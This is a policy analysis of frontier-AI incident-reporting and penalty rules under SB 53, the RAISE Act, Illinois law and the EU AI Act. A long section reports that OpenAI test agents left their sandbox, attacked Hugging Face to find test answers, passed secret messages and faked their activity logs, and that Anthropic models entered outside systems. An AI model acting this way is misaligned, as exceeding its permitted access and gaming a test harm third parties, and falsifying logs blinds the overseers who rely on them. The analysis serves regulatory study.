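Gomez and colleagues examined which AI incidents a set of reporting rules would cover. They first built a framework of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident warrants an international response. These include whether AI caused the harm, how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders, and whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones. One criterion calls for immediate escalation of three events, even without confirmed harm: help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; theft of model weights; and the developer's loss of control.

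They then worked through ten documented incidents as a tabletop exercise. For each, they asked whether the framework would have escalated it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the facts to see when the result would change. The framework escalated five incidents, including a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign and a wave of non-consensual deepfakes. It produced a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of those discarded was an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison, which suggests that even a framework with a special rule for weapons can miss such a threat.

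Gomez and colleagues tested their own framework on the ten cases, identified where it had trouble, and then looked for the same weaknesses in the wording of SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They did not run either law through the cases, so their findings about the laws are legal analysis informed by the exercise and don't measure how many incidents either law would miss.

The most important gap they identified concerns events that a developer can see but whose consequences it can't. A company's monitoring might show that a user obtained working instructions for a chemical weapon, or that someone copied the model's weights. Any injury would then happen outside the company's systems. A rule that waits for confirmed harm therefore depends on information that the company is unlikely to have. They proposed that an incident should be escalated before harm when three conditions hold together:

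- there is little time to intervene;
- severe and irreversible harm is very likely if nobody acts;
- no single party can see both the source of the danger and the resulting harm.

Weight theft usually meets the condition about time, because nobody can recall a model once copies have spread. It also meets the condition about visibility, because the developer knows about the theft but not what the thieves are doing, while the police may know about an attack but not which model helped with it. The condition about likelihood is harder to meet, because a thief might want to sell the model or avoid paying for it, and most thefts may lead to no severe harm. If a legislature applied the conditions strictly to each case, a developer could often argue that the likelihood was too low. The framework avoids this by listing weight theft in advance, so nobody has to estimate the likelihood each time. Gomez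 and colleagues took the idea from the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require countries to report any case of smallpox without waiting for an outbreak.

The exercise also exposed a problem with harms that accumulate. At its peak, the deepfake incident involving the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. A single image might rank as a moderate harm, but millions would rank as severe. The framework escalated the case only because it grouped incidents with a common cause. SB 53 has no such grouping rule, which Gomez and colleagues connect to its focus on a single incident. They contrast it with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial companies to combine technology failures that share a root cause. Under a rule like DORA's, the five hospital attacks could have counted together if they all exploited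 the same weakness in the model.

Their account of severity isn't entirely consistent. They report that the deepfake case passed the framework's severity test once they grouped the images, but also that it didn't reach the required level in any single category of harm. The result may therefore partly reflect their own judgement that the case was obviously serious.

Some harms are hard to identify as incidents because they have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. If the presence of such users triggered a report, developers would always be under a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues suggest adapting the approach of banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution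 of the harm would trigger a report.

### Whether lower triggers would produce too many reports

A broader list could bring the agency more reports than it can use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats how to triage incident information as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The report also recommends that California ensure government receives enough information on serious incidents. These aims can conflict, because a broader duty to report gives officials more evidence but also more to sort through.

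The Carnegie report generally argues for collecting more incident reports. It describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but the public may suffer serious harm if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks. Reports that arrive only after an injury provide little evidence about dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. The governor's expert panel similarly recommended expanding and speeding up incident reporting.

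In the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025), the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that SB 53 makes developers spend time and resources on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". The group was criticising the whole law, but its complaint is also the best available defence of the injury requirement. Someone can check whether an injury happened, whereas an increased risk is an estimate, and a cautious company that had to report such risks might submit dozens of doubtful cases to protect itself.

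A legal trigger can produce more cases than a regulator's staff can handle, as it has in California. The Bureau of Investigations at the state's workplace safety regulator must investigate specified violations when one worker dies or five or more suffer serious injuries. National Law Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 3* reports that 2,300 to 2,800 cases a year fall within the bureau's jurisdiction and that it can investigate only some of them, even after the state budget added 14 positions. A new law will widen the bureau's triggers again in January 2027.

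The comparison exaggerates the danger for Cal OES. The bureau covers employers across a state of about 39 million people and conducts criminal investigations, whereas Cal OES has to review reports from the few companies that train frontier models. Thefts of frontier model weights should also be rare, and even 20 reports of them in a year would be important news. The objection is much stronger against a duty to report every near miss or suspicious output. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers' monitoring systems already produce many alerts that people have to check by hand, and a duty to forward them all would move that work to the state.

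The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, particularly when the same failure recurs or one model causes harm across many deployments. Suppose an update makes a model hide its actions from its developer in 10,000 sessions. If each session were a separate incident, the developer would send Cal OES 10,000 nearly identical reports. If it could group incidents by cause, as financial companies do under DORA, it would send one report giving the number of sessions.

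## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of California's reporting rule

AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems about six months after SB 53 took effect. Nobody appears to have been physically injured, and California's emergency services office said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated test environment. The models found a way onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to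 leave the test environment or attack another company.

The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, reports 17,600 hacking actions in the intrusion between July 9 and July 13. More than 1,200 agents (separate running copies of a model) coordinated through an improvised message board, and more than 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents were responsible. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. The model that did most to drive the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

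Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and made it public on July 16. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21. It later told legislators that it had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data.

Most of what is public about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI and two research organisations it invited in, METR and Redwood Research. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, so their findings are much better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI.

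### What the state said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53's reporting requirement. He also said that the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta came to light through "voluntary public disclosure, not a reporting obligation under existing legislation" (transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). A Cal OES spokesperson later told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

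Snow was answering a question at a hearing, not issuing a reasoned decision. He didn't specify which threshold he meant, even after Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, listed several, including computing power and harm to 50 people. Earlier in the hearing, she had described loss of control as reportable only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Those figures come from the definition of catastrophic risk; the reporting clause on loss of control requires only one injury.

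The Assembly's background paper made a different mistake by omitting deception of the developer from the incidents that must be reported. It listed only those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Snow didn't discuss deception either. His conclusion may still be right, but neither his testimony nor the paper shows that anyone had checked the intrusion against all four kinds of incident.

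### The intrusion and the four kinds of incident

LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in its commentary on the case that three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The clause on model weights doesn't apply, regardless of what the agents copied, because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury.

The clause on loss of control also doesn't apply, for the same reason. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital and one patient had been hurt as a result, OpenAI might have had to report it within 15 days.

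The third clause covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The intrusion resembled such a risk in kind, since the definition lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one possible cause of catastrophic harm, but the known harm was far below 51 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face's losses might be enough on the looser reading of the clause, which would count smaller harm from a foreseen catastrophic danger. But that reading could make almost every unsupervised cyberattack reportable, however small, and a court would probably hesitate to adopt it.

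The remaining question is whether the agents used deception. METR's findings, as Pho summarised them, include agents leaving secret messages for each other and faking parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are the better evidence, because a false log can mislead the people who rely on it to supervise a model. If the agents altered the logs to hide their activity from OpenAI, they used deception to get around its monitoring, but it is less clear that they were subverting a control if they did it only to get a better score on the test.

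OpenAI could also rely on the exemption for evaluations. The exemption covers deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and this evaluation was designed to measure hacking. KQED described the exemption too broadly when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI might still argue that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a hacking test is likely to elicit deception. That argument is reasonable for the machines that the models had permission to attack, but much weaker for the records that OpenAI used to monitor its own models.

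The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside company without human direction, and their developer didn't notice for a week, which is fairly strong evidence of such a risk. But Hugging Face found that most skilled hackers could have used the same techniques, although the agents worked much faster. OpenAI could also argue that the models it sells have safeguards that were missing from the test. That argument is weaker, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release.

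The deception clause could therefore have applied, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it did. Snow testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings. The office's statement to Pho came after publication and, as quoted, doesn't mention deception. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, said at the hearing, 20 days after the company announced its role, that he could not yet give a legal classification of the incident. If the clause applied and the reporting period began with that announcement, the report was due on August 5.

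European law may have a similar gap. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. That argument applies better to the prototype than to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

An incident can violate other laws even if SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report it. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Fifteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI saying it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, according to MLex (2026).

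### Whether the models went "rogue"

Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected both "rogue" and "loss of human control". Common Dreams quotes her argument that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward function, the rule that defines success for a model. In her view, the AI was working on a task that OpenAI had assigned it and given it the access to do. She added that few people understand the limits of isolated test environments or the tools developers give models in them.

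Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute agreed that the models were trying to do well on a test, but stressed that no malicious person was using them and that "the AI itself was the attacker".

Khlaaf's explanation helps correct the idea that the models developed a wish to escape. It also puts the responsibility on OpenAI, which designed the test and chose the safeguards. But the event is just as important to a regulator, because a model that attacks an outside company to improve its test score can do as much damage as one with some other motive.

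The choice of words could matter in law because SB 53 doesn't define loss of control. A developer could use an argument like Khlaaf's to claim that it never lost control, since the model was pursuing its assigned goal. Lindsay told legislators that the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said the relevant factors include whether the model was working towards its assigned objective and whether humans could contain it.

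Anthropic's incidents are harder still to classify. Its witness, Kyla Guru, said that its models had not broken out of a test environment. An outside vendor had left internet access open by mistake, and the models, still treating the task as an exercise, used it to get into three organisations' systems. Under the present rule, these details don't affect whether the incidents must be reported, because no one was injured. If California removed the injury requirement without defining loss of control, developers would have to decide whether incidents like these qualified before they could decide whether to report them.

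### What voluntary disclosure can and can't replace

OpenAI told the public about its role even though, on the state's reading, it had no duty to tell Cal OES anything. Bauer-Kahan suggested that the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than what the state would receive under SB 53. She may be right in this case, because a report under the Act can be short and is confidential, whereas OpenAI published a long technical account.

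A company that discloses voluntarily also decides what to disclose and when. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, so it could not have kept the whole event secret. According to Pho, Reuters reported in September that it had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

Disclosing incidents promptly can also help other developers find their own failures. Anthropic discovered its three incidents only after OpenAI's announcement led it to search about 141,000 of its test logs. A regulator that received early reports of escapes could ask every frontier developer to make the same check.

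The Hugging Face intrusion shows that the reporting rule can miss a large attack on another company, but the known cases do not show how often the rule misses serious events. Companies or journalists chose to publish those cases, and there may be others. Developers may also have reported incidents that the public does not know about, because the reports are confidential. When Bauer-Kahan asked whether the state's portal had received any reports, Snow described his office's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. An estimate would require both the number of reports and the number of serious incidents.

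### Wiener, Newsom and the bill that came before

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047. Shortly after the intrusion, he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but didn't consider the work finished. By September he thought the veto of SB 1047 had been a mistake. He told Pho he believed that bill would have covered the incident, because an event could trigger it in several ways.

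Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, said that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and to duties to prevent incidents of this kind. The limits on METR and Redwood's investigation partly support his point about audits, since an auditor with legal rights of access would depend less on a company's permission. It is much less certain that a yearly audit would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment before the agents did.

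Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security" by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models. The Hugging Face intrusion is poor evidence for this objection because it involved some of the most capable models in existence. Anthropic's incidents support it somewhat better, because one of the models involved was not a frontier model. But the objection also applies to SB 53, which covers only models above a computing threshold. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". After the intrusion, his office answered criticism of the veto by pointing out that he had signed SB 53 and that its design allows for updates.

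Amendments to SB 53 itself narrowed parts of California's reporting rule. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office about an earlier version of the bill gave major cyberattacks and loss of model control as examples of reportable incidents and did not mention injury. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) then recorded amendments that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". California could therefore have kept a broader reporting rule without reviving SB 1047's audits or shutdown requirement.

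### OpenAI's proposed change

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

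It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would require no minimum number of victims and would cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

The reference to training and evaluation is a smaller change than it sounds, because SB 53 already applies to a company that has begun to train a frontier model, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The injury requirement excluded the intrusion under three of the four clauses, and would have done so even if the models had been on sale. Covering a model's training period would not help much if a developer still had to wait for an injury before reporting.

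The proposal would also leave out some serious events. In a separate incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, a model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the model didn't bypass GitHub's security or expose anyone's confidential information, the escape would not count. An agent that falsified its developer's logs without touching another company's systems would not count either. Press accounts of the request also describe a duty to monitor for these incidents, not to report them. The legislature would have to add the new category to the list of reportable incidents to ensure that the state learns of them.

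OpenAI may have commercial reasons for its request. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the change could help the company keep its lead, because smaller competitors would find the safeguards harder to afford. This concern is strongest for monitoring and security, which OpenAI described as costly. Reporting an incident that a company has already found should cost far less.

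### Whether California changed the rule

California does not appear to have amended the reporting rule by December 2026. At the August hearing, Snow said that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed. On November 10, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California "will need" to ensure. That same month, the governor's expert panel made its recommendations, including the 48-hour deadline. The shorter deadline alone would not have made OpenAI report the Hugging Face intrusion if, as Cal OES maintains, the event was not reportable.

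## When a regulator can impose penalties

Under the laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU, a regulator can fine a large developer before any of its models has hurt anyone. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, came closest to requiring harm before a fine, because amendments that August limited most of its fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.

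### What a regulator has to prove

| Law | Who acts | State of mind required | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Attorney General, in court | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | New York Attorney General, in court | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois Attorney General, in court | None | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
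| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission, by its own decision | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state figures come from AGORA's archived text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, and the bill text published by the Illinois General Assembly. Latham & Watkins gives the same penalties for the Illinois Act as signed.

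In each state, the attorney general must show that the company is a large frontier developer and that it committed one of the listed breaches: a missing or deficient document, a prohibited false statement, a failure to report an incident, a failure to follow its own framework or, in Illinois, a missed audit. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone was hurt, that the breach made a disaster more likely, or that the company meant to break the law. Harm can still affect the size of the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

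According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model only if the breach was intentional or negligent. The American laws have no such condition. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists the punishable breaches, which include infringing the Act's relevant provisions, giving the Commission misleading information, ignoring a measure it has requested, and refusing it access to a model. A company that forgot to answer a request for documents could therefore be found negligent and fined, even if its model had worked perfectly.

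### Breaches that need no victim

A missing document is the easiest breach to prove, since anyone can check a company's website. Proving that a published document is deficient is harder. SB 53 penalises failure to publish a "compliant" document, so a framework that omits one of the ten required topics, such as cybersecurity, doesn't comply. But California only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A single vague paragraph on cybersecurity might satisfy California's wording but not New York's.

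To penalize a company for a statement, the attorney general must show that it was materially false or misleading. Suppose a company announces that outside experts found no serious biological risk in its new model, when the experts had warned that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The state could seek a penalty on the day of the announcement. If the company had relied on a summary that misreported the experts' findings, it might avoid a penalty, because the laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

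Harm is most often a condition of a fine when a developer fails to report an event. The failure is punishable only if the event was a critical safety incident, and most kinds of critical safety incident require an injury. If Cal OES is right that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion, the Attorney General can't fine OpenAI for not reporting it.

The official who sues may also be different from the one who receives the reports. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) describes an earlier version of SB 53 in which the Attorney General would have set up the reporting system and reviewed the reports. Under the enacted law, Cal OES receives the reports and doesn't have to pass them on. Illinois developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. In New York, the office that receives the reports must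 consider passing them to the attorney general.

A company can also break the law by violating its own framework, even if no one is harmed. If it promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model above a certain level of hacking ability, and then releases such a model untested, it has broken the law on the day of release. Such violations are hard for the state to detect because SB 53 requires no audit and lets companies redact what they publish, although they must keep the redacted information for five years. An attorney general will often depend on an employee to report the violation.

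Illinois's audits should make this easier from 2028. The auditor must describe any material failure to follow the rules it checks, and the state receives a redacted copy of the report. Since most companies will probably use one framework nationwide, an Illinois audit could give California's Attorney General the evidence for a case.

The rule gives developers a reason to make few and vague commitments, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to run ten specific tests. A developer can also drop a commitment by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

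New York and Illinois have a separate, smaller penalty for paperwork violations. A large frontier developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If it doesn't file the statement, or doesn't correct false information, the state agency can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing, without going to court.

### How much the fines matter

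For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine is $300 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue. New York's law originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but Morrison Foerster reports that the 2026 amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

The penalty can depend on what counts as one violation, which none of the state laws defines. If a framework is missing for 100 days, the attorney general might argue for 100 violations and the company for one. The company has the better argument in New York and Illinois, because their legislatures set a daily penalty for the ownership statement but not for a missing framework.

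Delaying the release of a major model by a few weeks could easily cost its developer more than $1 million. A company that cared only about the fine might therefore release the model and pay. The state laws rely more on the embarrassment of a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules than on the fine. Such a finding may matter a great deal to a company that sells to hospitals and governments, and less to others.

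### SB 1047 and the August 2024 amendments

SB 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, hire auditors and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the official summary in the June 5 text of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), the Attorney General could have recovered a civil penalty for a violation. The summary did not include a requirement that harm occur. Developers would also have had to certify their compliance each year under penalty of perjury, which is a crime.

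In August, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that narrowed this power. Under the California Legislature's *SB 1047* as amended, the Attorney General could seek the main fine only for a violation that did one of the following:

- caused death or bodily harm;
- caused harm to property, or its theft;
- constituted an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been over $10 million.

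This condition required actual harm or an imminent threat, and one injured person or any damaged property was enough harm to meet it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said in *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* that the bill let the Attorney General sue if a company's AI "created mass harm". That confuses the condition for a fine with the much higher harm count in the definition of critical harm, which set out the dangers developers had to prevent.

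The causation requirement would have been a bigger obstacle than the amount of harm required. Suppose a developer ignored the duty to hire an auditor, and a criminal later used its model to disable a hospital, killing one patient. To fine the developer, the Attorney General would have had to show that the missing audit caused the death, perhaps by proving that an auditor would have found a weakness and that the company would then have fixed it. Failures to publish or report are even less directly connected to injuries, so the state could rarely have fined a developer for one unless the failure itself posed an imminent threat.

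The amended bill left some fines without this condition, including fines for auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations and for developers who retaliated against whistleblowers. Oddly, California could have fined an auditor for lying about a harmless model, but probably not a developer for failing to hire an auditor.

The Attorney General could still have asked a court for an injunction, an order to obey the law. The bill listed this remedy separately and did not require harm. An injunction could have forced the developer to hire an auditor, although Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, pointed out that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The amendments restricted the Attorney General's power to take legal action without removing it, which some accounts missed. TechRepublic's *Controversial California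 AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Anthropic had successfully asked for the removal of language about such action. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes* described the amendments more accurately, saying they focused liability on events "after they have happened, rather than before".

### Reasons for the amendment and objections to it

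Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and supported the bill, said the limit on fines was a response to concerns about "premature enforcement". Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) attributed it to the technology industry's wish to protect innovation. Anthropic had argued in a letter to legislators that companies were still working out the best safety practices, so the law should hold them responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing how to prevent them.

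This argument is strong against the bill's central duty, because there was no agreed standard for "reasonable care" in releasing a frontier model. An attorney general who sued over a model that had hurt no one would have been asking a court to overrule the forecast of the company's engineers. After an accident, the court would at least know what had gone wrong.

The argument for waiting until harm occurs is much weaker for duties that are easy to check. A regulator can tell whether a company has hired an auditor or published its safety plan without relying on unsettled science, and learns nothing relevant by waiting for a death. The amendment treated these duties the same as those that depend on such science. SB 53 later separated the two more sensibly by leaving out the duty of reasonable care and allowing fines for missing documents and broken promises from the first day.

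Another objection is that the alternative condition for penalties, an imminent threat, would have worked badly for the dangers that most worried the bill's supporters. A model that can help with a biological weapon may be available for a year before anyone misuses it. The risk is serious throughout that time, but a developer could have argued that it was not "imminent" on any particular day.

The concession did not save the bill from Newsom's veto.

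### The scale of fines that SB 53 dropped

Earlier versions of SB 53 had graded fines, which the Assembly's privacy committee explained in July 2025. The size of the fine appears to have depended on whether the developer knew about the violation and whether the violation created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. If the scale worked this way, a developer could have faced the highest fines before anyone was hurt.

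According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million. The enacted text has no scale and provides only that the amount should depend on the "severity of the violation". When judging severity, a court could reasonably consider the risk that a violation created, but it no longer has fixed steps to follow. The same maximum now applies to a knowing violation that endangers thousands of people and an accidental one that endangers nobody.

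### Shavell's test for waiting until harm occurs

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, compares safety rules, which apply before any harm, with lawsuits by victims, which follow an injury. Lawsuits can also make a company careful, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. He argued that which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. Most of this comparison also applies to fines that require harm, since they too come after an injury, although the state brings the case instead of the victim.

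The best reason to wait for an accident before imposing penalties is that a company may understand its own risks better than officials do, so a rule written by officials may demand useless precautions and miss useful ones. A frontier developer does know more about its models than a state agency, because it sees the test results before release and the records of use afterwards. But its knowledge has gaps. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a government may know more than any developer about who is trying to build a biological weapon. SB 53 partly avoids the problem by letting each developer write its own framework and then fining it for departures. This lets the state use the company's knowledge without waiting for an accident, but the state then depends on the company's willingness to set itself demanding rules.

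The developer's ability to pay points the other way, at least for the largest harms. A company can't lose more than it owns. If the yearly chance of a disaster is p, the most that the company can expect to lose from it in a year is:

p × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a pandemic that does $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage to society is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million a year, because it can't lose more than its assets. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved.

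For companies that the states can fine, inability to pay is mainly a problem in disasters far larger than the harm count. The same company could pay in full for an incident that did $1 billion in damage. A frontier developer with $100 million in assets could not, but the state laws don't allow fines against developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

A cap on fines creates the same weakness even for a rich company. Under the amended SB 1047, a developer that had spent $500 million on computing power for a model faced a fine of at most $50 million for a first violation. If the chance of incurring that fine were one in 1,000 each year, the expected fine would be $50,000 a year. The bill also allowed damages, which could have been far higher. A $1 million maximum fine for a missing framework deters more than the $50 million one because the state is almost certain to notice the breach.

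Shavell also considered the chance that a company would escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. An attorney general can solve part of this problem by acting when no single victim has lost enough to sue, but tracing the harm remains difficult. After a poisoning, the police might never learn that the attacker had used an AI model, let alone which one. If the state could trace only one in four such attacks to the right developer, the developer's expected fine would fall by three quarters. Illinois's audits matter because departures from an internal framework can stay hidden too.

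Waiting for harm before imposing penalties is usually cheaper to administer, because it costs little in years without accidents, while officials who enforce safety rules must be paid every year. For frontier AI, the saving would be small. Only a few companies train frontier models, officials read documents under the state laws but do not approve releases, and New York and Illinois charge developers for the expense. A lawsuit over 50 deaths, with experts arguing about what a model contributed, could easily cost more than several years of this supervision.

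Shavell concluded that neither approach is best alone and that the right mix varies with the activity. For frontier AI, the risk that harm can't be traced to a developer, or is more than the developer can pay for, is a good reason to allow penalties before anyone is hurt. Developers' greater knowledge is a reason to let them choose many of their own precautions. Shavell's argument supports penalties before harm more clearly than it supports the penalties the states adopted, because the safety rules he considered required companies to act safely. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it, so a developer with a weak plan can comply fully and still be dangerous.

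### Enforcement by December 2026

Regulators do not appear to have concluded any enforcement action under these laws by December 2026. California had been able to act for most of a year, but New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in effect. In the EU, the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 of the AI Act until August 2, 2026.

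In the best-known allegation under SB 53, a watchdog group called The Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI disputed this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General would not have had to prove any injury, only what the framework required and what OpenAI did. The dispute over wording shows that even this could be hard to prove, because OpenAI wrote the framework.

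California Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion had not led to a publicly announced penalty. The intrusion could still matter under SB 53, even if OpenAI didn't have to report it, because the law requires a developer's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. If OpenAI didn't follow its framework on those points, Bonta could seek a fine without showing that anyone was injured.

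## When a government can stop a model

The three state laws give no official the power to halt a model because it is dangerous. In 2026, members of Congress and the AI company Anthropic drafted federal bills that would create such a power. Two of the drafts set a threshold of 50 people and apply it to foreseeable harm, so the government could act before a model had hurt anyone. The drafts differ much more on who decides, how imminent the harm must be and how strong the evidence must be.

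### The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The federal government had already used export controls to force two models offline that year. On June 12, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before sharing its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it shut both models down for everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on June 30 and access returned the next day.

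Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic's own tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an obvious interest in its test results, but the executives shared its doubts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration had given no public explanation.

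The government did not have to forecast a number of deaths, get an outside evaluator's opinion or persuade a judge. The episode shows that officials can act within hours, which could be vital in a real emergency, and that they can shut down a commercial product on disputed evidence without giving public reasons. The bills that followed differ in how much weight they give to each of these points.

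### How Anthropic's draft would halt a model

On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft bill, the AEGIS Act. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, the government could halt a model through five steps. The account below combines Politico's report, as relayed by CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, with analysis by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI.

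1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, periodically examines the developer and its models. The developer can pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator finds an "imminent enumerated risk", it must report this to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.
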